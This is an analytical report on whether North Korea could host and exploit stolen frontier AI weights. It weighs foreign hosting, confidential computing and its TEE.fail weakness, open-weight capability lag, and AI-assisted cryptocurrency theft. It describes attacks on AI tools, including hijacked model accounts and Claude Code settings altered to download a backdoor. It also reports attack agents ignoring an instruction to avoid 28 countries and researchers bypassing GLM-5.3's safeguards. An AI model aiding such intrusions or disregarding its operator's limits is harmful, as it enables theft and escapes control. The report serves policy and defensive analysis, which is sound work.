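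North Korea might find it harder to staff the machines than to find a place to put them. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) argues that IT workers and hacking units overlap less than the monitoring team's report suggests. In one case, the workers' skills were closer to writing smart contracts, the small programs that run on a blockchain, than to the laundering techniques of advanced hacking units. Neither skill helps much with spreading a model across sixteen accelerators, so Pyongyang would probably have to send specialists.

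The host state would be best placed to find and close such a site. Chinese and Russian companies carry North Korea's internet traffic, so the authorities there can see the volume and destination of data passing between Pyongyang and a local address, even if they can't read it. By July 2026, Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina had taken what the monitoring team considered meaningful steps against the IT workers' networks, according to Greig's *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (2026). The team gave 35 countries advance notice of its next report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and publicity may have helped. A server room in Laos would therefore be a riskier investment than one in China or Russia, unless Beijing or Moscow decided to act.

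### What Kimsuky ran on its own server

The closest observed case involves the espionage group Kimsuky. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up tools for running open-weight models on a server it also used to control malware, test new attacks and manage stolen data. Genians had spent months tracking the group's infrastructure and analysing its logs.

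It found traces of three programs, Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, which let people run models on their own machines without sending anything to an AI company. Someone had started Ollama, because it had left the pair of key files it creates the first time it runs. GPT4All had left a database that it creates when a user connects it to a collection of documents. The program can then search those documents to answer questions, which would be a convenient way to sort through stolen files.

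The hackers had also collected software for building agents, turning speech into text and running models on Nvidia chips. They had saved Korean-language tutorials too. Genians found no training data or fine-tuned models and concluded that the group was still learning to fit existing AI into its attacks.

The evidence linking the activity to North Korea includes typed text with North Korean spellings and a computer whose manufacturer appeared as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. Genians cautioned that the brand name alone could not establish where the computer came from. The operators also used a Chinese-language office program. The logs show that they were still using commercial AI, translating a question into English and pasting it into ChatGPT.

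All of these findings come from one firm. The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* noted that nobody could independently verify them, although it mistook the three programs for models. The newsletter *The Offline Turn* (cyberwarrior76, 2026) found the evidence credible and consistent with the group's earlier behaviour, but uncorroborated. But it overstates one finding by treating a recovered request to search for wallet passwords as a question to an AI system. Genians found the text on the clipboard but no record that anyone had submitted it.

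Even if Genians is right on every point, what Kimsuky did falls far short of hosting a stolen frontier model. The company did not identify the models, the accelerators or the country where the server was. Ollama and its rivals are popular for running small models on one personal computer, and the logs contain no sign of a model spread over many chips. Kimsuky also had little to lose if someone copied its open-weight models. The case does show that North Korean hackers value AI that no outside company can monitor, and are willing to run it on a machine connected to the internet.

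### A willing foreign partner

A university, company or government agency could knowingly let North Korea use its computers. Customer screening would be useless, because the partner would already know who the customer was. The partner could provide anything from one server in a laboratory to a share of a national computing centre. North Korea might offer money, stolen data or access to the model in return.

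North Korean scientists have contacts abroad who might be able to help. 38 North mapped joint research and found that several universities in northeastern China were especially active, including Northeastern University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University. Their North Korean partners included Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. These links consist of research papers, and writing a paper together is a much smaller step than hosting stolen American technology.

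North Korean hackers also have Chinese connections. According to The Record's report on the monitoring team's 2025 findings, North Korea regularly relied on Chinese infrastructure and financial institutions and used at least 19 Chinese banks to launder stolen funds. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) examined files that other hackers had taken from a suspected Kimsuky operator and found Chinese-language tools and infrastructure, along with possible logistical support. Neither account establishes that Chinese officials approved, and an operator may use Chinese servers simply because they are nearby and easy to pay for.

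A partner's staff would be the most likely source of a leak, and a large arrangement would involve many of them. The partner could also end the arrangement at any time, for example after a warning from its government or a threat of US sanctions, and North Korea would have no legal recourse.

### Hijacked accounts

Criminals already steal computing power through other people's accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a wave of attacks that Google calls "LLMJacking", in which hackers take over a company's access to AI models. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before they cut off the intruders. Google attributed the attacks to various financially motivated groups and did not name North Korea.

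At $3 an hour each, $100,000 would rent nearly 1,400 accelerators for a day. The comparison makes this route look more useful than it is, because the attackers mostly wanted access to commercial models, which doesn't help in running a stolen one. A thief with weights needs control of the accelerators themselves. The intruders in one of the Fireworks breaches came closer to that when they reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider and ran unauthorised work on them.

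Large bills soon attract attention, so this route suits short bursts of work better than a permanent service. Putting stolen weights there is also reckless, because investigators will examine the machines once the victim discovers the intrusion, and they may find both the model and evidence of who was using it. A thief who can hijack a company's access to the newest commercial models might prefer to use those instead of uploading the stolen weights.

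### Whoever runs the machine may copy the weights

Running the model on computers abroad gives North Korea more computing power, but anyone who controls those computers may be able to copy the weights. Copying a terabyte over a ten-gigabit connection takes about a quarter of an hour, and North Korea might never find out. Whoever copied the weights could then run the model independently, pass it to others or tell the original developer about the theft.

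An ordinary cloud provider would have little reason to copy the weights. It has many customers, doesn't normally look through their files and would lose business if it stole them. The danger grows once someone learns what the files are. An intelligence service in the host state could order the provider to copy them, and a criminal reseller could copy them on its own initiative.

Ordinary encryption can protect weights on a disk or in transit between machines, so police who seized a switched-off server might get nothing useful. But to run the model, the software has to decrypt the weights into memory, which the machine's administrator can usually read. There are ways to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but they are still far too slow for a model of this size.

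Confidential computing is a more practical defence. It uses a protected area inside the processor and accelerator that the administrator's software cannot read. The customer uploads encrypted weights. The chips then produce a signed statement identifying the software running in the protected area, and the customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates. The customer sends the key only after this check, and the software decrypts the weights there. Nvidia has offered this feature only since the H100, and the host has to make it available.

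This would probably stop a curious administrator or a dishonest reseller with no special equipment, but it is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's too. A host could then fake the signed statement, and the customer would send the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

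Chip makers can make such attacks harder, but an intelligence service has more money and time to carry them out than a university laboratory. North Korea would also have to trust certificates from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, American companies, to protect weights stolen from another American company. Confidential computing does not stop a host from noticing the payments, cutting the connection or switching off the power.

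If North Korea ran its own machines in China or Russia, it would control the administrator's password, but the local authorities could still raid the building while the servers were running or pressure the staff to hand over the keys. Confidential computing reduces the number of people who could copy the weights, but it protects least against the governments of the countries most likely to host them.

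North Korea's safest choice would be to keep the stolen model on a few machines at home and run open-weight models on rented computers. It would have reason to move the stolen model abroad if it had an urgent job that needed thousands of agents, or if it had already sold copies and so had less secrecy to protect. The risk would also matter less once open-weight models had nearly caught up, because North Korea would lose little if a host copied the stolen model. By then, though, it would also lose little by using an open-weight model instead.

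## What stolen weights add to models anyone can download

The value of a theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the open-weight models North Korea can download. Researchers usually express the difference as a capability lag, the number of months open-weight models take to match closed ones on the same tests. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and seven months. The lag doesn't account for safeguards, running costs or unreleased models, any of which could matter more than an extra month or two of lag.

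### How researchers measure the lag

The basic method is to take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the time between them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

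The research group Epoch AI also has an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, the group found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its October 2025 estimate as about three months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which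 was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It trusted the network result less because it has only a few such networks.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a similar estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

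### Why the figures differ

Some of the difference comes from the abilities tested. Epoch AI found a lag of four months overall, six to seven months on hacking, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But open-weight models don't always lag more on hacking than overall. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 as similar on hacking to a closed model four months older, and similar overall to one six months older.

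The choice of tests within a subject matters too. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 and 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Both scores were close to the maximum, leaving little room for a difference to show. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. An index with many easy tests will therefore make the lag look small. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on CAISI's own software test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

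The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open-weight model had come out. Closed models also improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). If it had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it more than three months before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

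One chart of a shrinking lag is weak evidence that open-weight models are about to catch up. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend in Artificial Analysis' headline index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation from a related index still gave a lag of three months.

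Two other estimates compare models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would take. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. A study of offensive hacking summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. For North Korea, four to seven months is probably the more relevant range, since its hackers are the most likely users of a stolen model.

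### How the advantage shrinks

A stolen model's lead can disappear quickly. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 came out around 1 September 2026. A thief who took its weights that day would have been ahead of downloadable models for 64 days, until the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the index. Getting an unfamiliar model to run well could have taken several weeks of that time. A thief who took the weights of its predecessor, Fable 5, in June would have stayed ahead for longer, but for no more than 148 days.

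The table shows a stolen model's remaining lead, in months, over the best open-weight model in some simplified cases. In each case, North Korea steals the model on its release day, and open-weight models then improve steadily.

| Months since the theft | 4-month lag, open models keep pace | 7-month lag, open models keep pace | 4-month lag, open models improve half as fast | 4-month lag, no new open models |
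|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The further downloadable models lag behind the stolen one, the larger the thief's lead and the longer it lasts. If getting the stolen model running takes a month, a three-month lag gives the thief a two-month lead that disappears over two months, while a seven-month lag gives it a six-month lead that disappears over six. The second lead is three times as large and lasts three times as long, so the total benefit is roughly nine times as great. The difference between estimates of three and seven months therefore matters more than it seems to.

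Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a stolen model with a four-month lead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best downloadable model can, and one with a two-month lead can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long. If the length doubled every four months, a four-month lead would mean tasks twice as long.

North Korea could try to extend the lead by training the stolen model further. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to additional training on the same base model. The two releases were only about two months apart, so further training can improve an existing base model a lot in a short time. But Z.ai has experienced researchers and many chips, while there is no evidence that North Korea has the hundreds of accelerators it would need for full fine-tuning.

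### If open releases slow or stop

A theft would be worth much more if developers stopped publishing strong models. Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3, which it at first gave only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. A delay like that would add only two weeks to a thief's lead. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in mid-2026 and decided against it.

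An American ban would not stop Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models. If they stopped publishing them, North Korea would have to rely on models like Ergo, and Raschka's figures suggest the lag would grow from about three months to six. If everyone stopped, the stolen model would stay ahead of every free one indefinitely, as in the last column of the table. But closed models would keep improving, so after a year the companies North Korea was trying to hack could be defending themselves with models a year newer than the stolen one.

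### What could make a theft worth more than the lag suggests

North Korea might steal a model before its release. Developers test new models internally first, and they hold some back longer because of security risks. If downloadable models trail the best released models by four months, and a thief takes a model three months before release, the stolen model starts with a seven-month lead over downloadable ones. Published measurements can't show how far ahead the best internal models are.

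The stolen model might also do something that free models can't do at all. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It says GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities, but its weights came out more than four months later. A thief who had Mythos Preview in April would have gained much more from those months than from the same lead in a period of gradual improvement.

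Some developers offer their best hacking models only to approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using theirs. If such a version is the ordinary model with looser filters, a thief gains little more than by stealing the ordinary model, because the filters don't come with the weights. If the developer trained it further on hacking, the thief also gets the benefit of that training. The same applies to versions for biologists, though the value of those versions for weapons is a separate matter.

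Stolen weights would also combine the ability of a closed model with the freedom of an open one. CAISI's tests suggest that the thief might have this freedom almost immediately. In those tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench with its outer filters off but the refusals Anthropic had trained into it still active. Those refusals evidently didn't prevent much of the work. A stolen copy would be in about the same position before the thief had done any fine-tuning.

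### What could make it worth less

Avoiding safeguards is a much smaller advantage of stealing weights if the models anyone can download hardly have any. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology useful for both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

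CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a purpose. A hacker could therefore avoid most refusals by leaving out the purpose. Z.ai said it had added protections to GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells a competing closed model, but the result fits what AISI and CAISI found with GLM-5.2.

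Free models can also be cheaper to run. At list prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. These prices include the sellers' profits, so they are a poor guide to what a thief would pay for chips and electricity, and a model's size is a better one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, would fit on one server with eight H100s, while a trillion-parameter model needs two such servers.

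North Korea would be short of chips, so it might do better with two copies of a weaker model than with one copy of a stronger one. Suppose the stolen model completes a task 50% of the time and the free one 30% of the time. Two independent attempts by the free model would have a 51% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts often aren't independent, because a model fails repeatedly at the same point. GLM-5.2 did this in AISI's network, where it kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Extra copies therefore help only with tasks that the free model can sometimes do.

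### Would a theft change much?

The argument that stolen weights would add something is that North Korea would get the abilities sooner. AISI says that defenders can use the best closed models to prepare during the lag before attackers get similar abilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If North Korea had stolen the model in April, it could have searched the same software while the defenders were still fixing it. A few months would be long enough to steal from a cryptocurrency exchange, and North Korea would keep the money after the model was out of date.

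The opposite view is that North Korea already has most of what it needs. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most criminal hacking, and that a privately run agent could help with many of the tasks involved. In early 2025, when open-weight models were far weaker, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China's DeepSeek AI model* made a similar point about military and hacking uses. Kimsuky was already experimenting with open-weight models on its own server.

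There is also little public evidence that strong free models have led to disaster. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Attacks may still have happened, since intrusions often stay hidden for much longer than that and investigators may never learn which model the attackers used. But if hackers are slow to use a free model, they would probably be slow to use a stolen one too, and the stolen model would lose its lead over free models in the meantime.

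The second view is more convincing for routine work such as translation, fake job applications and ordinary programming, which free models already do well. The first is more convincing for finding and exploiting new flaws in well-defended software, where CAISI measured a much larger difference between models. North Korea would gain most by stealing a model just after a jump in hacking ability, ideally before its release. Even then, it would need to have servers and engineers ready. If it took a year to get the model working, it would probably do better to download the newest free one.

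## Using the model for hacking, fraud and spying

Hacking would require less change in what North Korea already does than any other use of a stolen model. Its hackers steal more cryptocurrency than anyone else and have begun to use AI in their work.

### Cryptocurrency thefts from 2021 to 2026

*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes more than $13 billion in losses from 2021 through 2026 to suspected North Korean hackers. Chainalysis also estimates that they caused almost 90% of all losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026. Their share was smaller in 2024, when, by Chainalysis's figures, they stole $1.34 billion in 47 incidents (Particle News, *North Korean hackers linked to $308M theft from Japanese crypto exchange*) and all hackers together stole $2.2 billion (SecurityWeek).

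| Year | Stolen by suspected North Korean hackers | Large thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million |
| 2025 | At least $1.4 billion | Bybit, $1.4 billion |
| 2026 | At least $7 billion | Binance, $6.3 billion; Bitget, $387 million; KelpDAO, nearly $300 million |

The totals for 2025 and 2026 include only the thefts listed beside them, so the true figures are higher. The remaining $3 billion or so of the $13 billion covers thefts from 2021 to 2023 and later thefts not listed.

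Chainalysis also found that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The Binance theft explains most of that rise. If the hackers took about $7 billion in 2026, they carried out about 38 attacks, and Binance accounts for roughly $165 million of the $185 million average.

The Bitget theft came shortly before the one at Binance. Bitget blamed North Korea and put its loss at more than $387 million. Nobody appears to have linked that theft to AI.

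### AI's part in the Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI dates the theft to about 29 October 2026 and blames TraderTraitor, also called Jade Sleet, one of the groups within Lazarus that work only for money.

Radcliffe (2026) reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that Binance first traced the break-in to an engineer's compromised laptop. Binance later found what it called additional points of breach. The attackers' tools destroyed themselves and their traces, so the account may still change. In November, Futurism reported that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

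That tool belonged to Binance. There is no public evidence that the attackers ran a strong model of their own, although such a model would be hard to detect because traces were destroyed.

### How North Korean groups use AI now

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described AI as helping hackers work faster while people still chose the targets and decided when to attack. Its main North Korean examples were IT workers who used AI to invent identities and keep up long deceptions. Microsoft had seen hackers experiment with AI agents, but not at scale, because agents were unreliable and risky in live operations. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (October 2026) found that North Korean groups were using AI more, though some had gone much further than others.

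In May, Google's threat analysts reported significant North Korean and Chinese interest in using AI to find software flaws, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*.

The most detailed recent case is in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. A suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026), the hackers used fake recruiters and fake video calls to persuade people to run a supposed technical fix. Google judged that a language model had probably written some of the code used after that. Once inside, the hackers changed the settings of the victim's copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that it downloaded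 a backdoor the next time somebody used it.

Google's most alarming finding in the same report was an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, which links several AI models to compare software before and after a fix, find the flaw, write an attack and launch it. The system has no stated connection to North Korea. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, notes that comments on the server were in Russian and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Markovic writes that attackers had already used the system this way without human involvement, but EconoTimes, more cautiously, reports that Google was describing what the system was set up to do, not attacks it had verified.

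Google also saw attackers using ready-made AI tools that companies normally use to test their own security. The users it identified were criminals and suspected Chinese spies. So the report is good evidence that North Korean hackers use AI to deceive people and write code, and that somebody has built an automatic exploit system, but it doesn't show that North Korea runs one.

### The stages of an operation

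A large theft involves several kinds of work, and a better model would help much more with some than with others. The ratings below compare a stolen frontier model with the best model North Korea could download, and are inferences from tests and known cases.

| Stage | Gain from the stolen model | What would still hold the hackers back |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Small | Access to private messages and contacts |
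| Winning trust | Small | Real accounts, faces and addresses |
| Finding flaws | Large for well-defended software | New fixes, and defenders with newer models |
| Moving through a network | Moderate | Detection, and payments that need human approval |
| Laundering | Very small | Frozen coins, and the need for willing launderers |

### Finding targets and reading stolen files

North Korean hackers already have more potential victims than they can easily examine. In September 2026, the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia warned about WaterPlum, a North Korean group that poses as an employer to infect job seekers' computers. It had infected more than 30,000 devices, according to *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers* (Starks, 2026). The group has to work out which of those devices belong to people who can move a company's money.

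A model could sort these files quickly. Suppose 30,000 devices each yield 50,000 tokens of messages and notes, or 1.5 billion tokens in all. If two H100 servers process 20,000 tokens a second, an assumed rate for a model built like Kimi K2, they would finish in about 21 hours. But recognizing that someone manages an exchange's wallets doesn't require a frontier model. A downloaded open-weight model could sort the files almost as well and keep them just as private.

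Much of spying involves reading documents. Kimsuky was apparently preparing to search documents with models on its own server. A stronger model might notice more in a technical archive. It would be most useful when the hackers had stolen a company's private source code, because they could search the code for flaws without sending it to a commercial AI service, whose staff might recognise it.

### Winning a victim's trust

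The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), a warning issued on 12 November, describes a scheme that brought in more than $400 million in 18 months. The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a fake video call. During the call, they play a real recording of the account's owner, pretend that the sound has failed, and persuade the new victim to install malware. They also record the new victim's face for the next call.

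The group behind the scheme is known as UNC1069, among other names. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026) lists UNC1069 as an alias of MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. So the hackers in Google's main North Korean example still depended mostly on stolen videos of real people. The FBI seized more than 900 of the stolen videos. It found that the group had begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, but that genuine recordings still made up the overwhelming majority.

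The hackers most need a hijacked account that the target already trusts, and a better model would not give them one. It could write more convincing messages in the account owner's style and keep many conversations going at once. But free models already write well, and a deepfake only has to look as good as ordinary webcam video. The stolen language model might not produce video, in which case the hackers would need a separate model to make deepfakes.

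Fake employment has similar limits. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes North Koreans using false identities and "laptop farms", where accomplices keep employers' computers running in the country where the worker claims to live. AI can do a growing share of the work, so one person might hold several jobs. But a stolen copy that ran 40 agents would be of little use to thousands of workers, who can use free models, paid accounts or the AI tools their employers give them.

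### Finding flaws in software

An exploit is a working attack on a flaw in software. Hackers can find a flaw themselves, or they can learn about it from a published fix and attack users who haven't installed the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how well an open-weight model could turn published fixes into exploits.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. It produced a working exploit for all six, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The result was a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which has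 since fixed it.

Each successful exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, not counting preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including failed experiments and a realistic test environment, and a new team would have to pay for some of that work again. But the fake video calls brought in about $100,000 every three or four hours, on average, over those 18 months.

The test also weakens the case for stealing weights, because GLM-5.3 is free. Ament and colleagues described their work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could, and none of the providers they used blocked or refused it.

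However, GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on that too. In CAISI's test on part of Chrome, Mythos Preview did far better than the older GLM-5.2, which suggests that a stolen frontier model would have a better chance. Ament and colleagues warn against reading too much into GLM-5.3's failure, since better instructions or a newer open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed. Early test results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be stronger at this kind of work.

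Closed models may also have an advantage with software whose source code is secret. Anthropic showed that Mythos could identify fixes in compiled Windows programs and turn them into exploits. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models could do this, but expected the threat to grow. Barry found that open-weight models trailed by six or seven months on hacking, so such abilities could be valuable to North Korea for that long.

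An attacker has already used a cheap open-weight model on a large scale. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes the security company GreyNoise's investigation of an attack on print-management software. One operator used a few hundred agents to attack flaws that had been public for four days. The first break-in came less than four hours after the agents started. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries, and the agents did not follow an instruction to avoid 28 countries. GreyNoise's findings, as reported in the article, don't link the operator to North Korea. Half the victims were schools, which are unlikely to hold cryptocurrency.

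### Moving through a network

Hackers who get into one computer usually have to reach others before they can steal anything valuable. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading frontier model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen is a contractor that calls for more government work on AI hacking and defence, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But GLM-5.2 got stuck partway through AISI's simulated network, which also suggests that strong closed models have an advantage in such attacks.

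Cryptocurrency theft involves difficulties that such tests mostly leave out. In the DMM Bitcoin case, a hacker posing as a recruiter tricked an employee of another company, Ginco, in March 2024. The hackers used the employee's access to enter Ginco's systems and later altered a legitimate DMM transaction. They had to understand how the two companies worked together and wait for a suitable payment. In the fake video-call scheme, the FBI found that hackers sometimes waited more than a year for a victim's balance to grow.

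Speed is less useful in such operations, and AI agents can be easy to detect. Google's analysts found that current AI attack tools gave up stealth for speed and left traces that made them easier to catch, though they expected this to improve. A mass attack can still succeed if it loses some victims that way, but detection could waste months of work for a team trying to rob a single exchange. Such a team would probably use a stolen model to read internal code and suggest next steps, and leave the final moves to people.

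### Laundering the money

After the Binance theft, the coins moved to a new wallet about every 25 seconds. The tracing company Elliptic counted some 40,000 transactions through about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was a more likely explanation than an AI agent. Chainalysis also saw signs that the launderers had prepared their procedures in advance.

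The launderers may not have been North Korean. Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen coins immediately to Chinese money launderers, for a lump sum or a percentage, and leaves them with the risk. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, has also reported on a Russian who specialises in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea.

About $3 billion of the Binance money had been frozen by early November. That is more than twice what North Korean hackers stole in 2024, and a better model would have done very little to save it. A model might help hackers find a better route through the exchanges, but it can't unfreeze coins or persuade a launderer to take billions of dollars that the FBI is tracking. If laundering already limits how much North Korea makes from hacking, some of the extra money from better hacking would never reach Pyongyang.

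### Why one small, secret copy would be enough

Hacking needs much less hardware than most large uses of AI. At the rental price assumed earlier, $3 an hour for each H100, Epoch AI's $1,000 would pay for 16 H100s, the number in two servers, for about 21 hours. The two servers that North Korea could probably get at home might therefore produce roughly one exploit of this kind a day. A model that needed five times as much computing would take four or five days. Both figures are rough because the $1,000 was an online service's price, which depends on how efficiently that service runs. A small team would still struggle to use so many exploits, since each one needs victims, servers and somebody to act on the results.

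The fake video calls brought in an average of about $730,000 a day, enough to cover the $500,000 to $1 million cost of the two servers in a day or two. The whole programme took more than $6 billion from 2021 through 2026, not counting Binance, or over $1 billion a year. If a stolen model increased that by 1%, it would add more than $10 million a year, before subtracting launderers' fees and frozen funds.

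North Korea could keep its possession of the model secret, and would have good reasons to, even though it can't hide its cryptocurrency thefts, since most cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers. If the developer discovered that the model had been stolen, it could run the same model on widely used software, find many of the same flaws, and help the software's makers fix them before North Korea used them. Anthropic and OpenAI already have programmes, called Glasswing and Daybreak, that give defenders early access to strong models to search for flaws. Cryptocurrency exchanges would also become more careful, and governments would start looking for the machines running the model. Investigators can sometimes tell that AI wrote a piece of code, but it is much harder to establish which model wrote it.

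### Do these hackers need a better model?

North Korean hackers stole billions of dollars with fake recruiters, stolen videos and patience. *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (Jerusalem Post, November 2026) reports security executive Ori Segal's argument that the Binance theft fits this pattern. Segal thought the only new element was the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool, and that no other step needed AI.

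Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most criminals have no reason to spend effort finding new flaws, because old ones still work on many victims. Writing in September, Sanabria saw no increase in attacks on flaws that had no fix yet. Google has since counted 22 such exploits in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That is one unusually high month, and the count doesn't show that AI was responsible, but it weakens the claim that these attacks had not increased.

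The objection is right about most of what these hackers do. A stolen model would be wasted on the fake job interviews, and probably wouldn't have made much difference to the Binance theft as Segal describes it. The objection is less convincing as a prediction. So far, the hackers have succeeded against victims they could reach by deceiving somebody. Companies that learn from the Binance case will give fewer employees the power to move large sums, which will make flaws in the software itself more valuable to the hackers. A frontier model's advantage over free ones is also largest against well-defended software.

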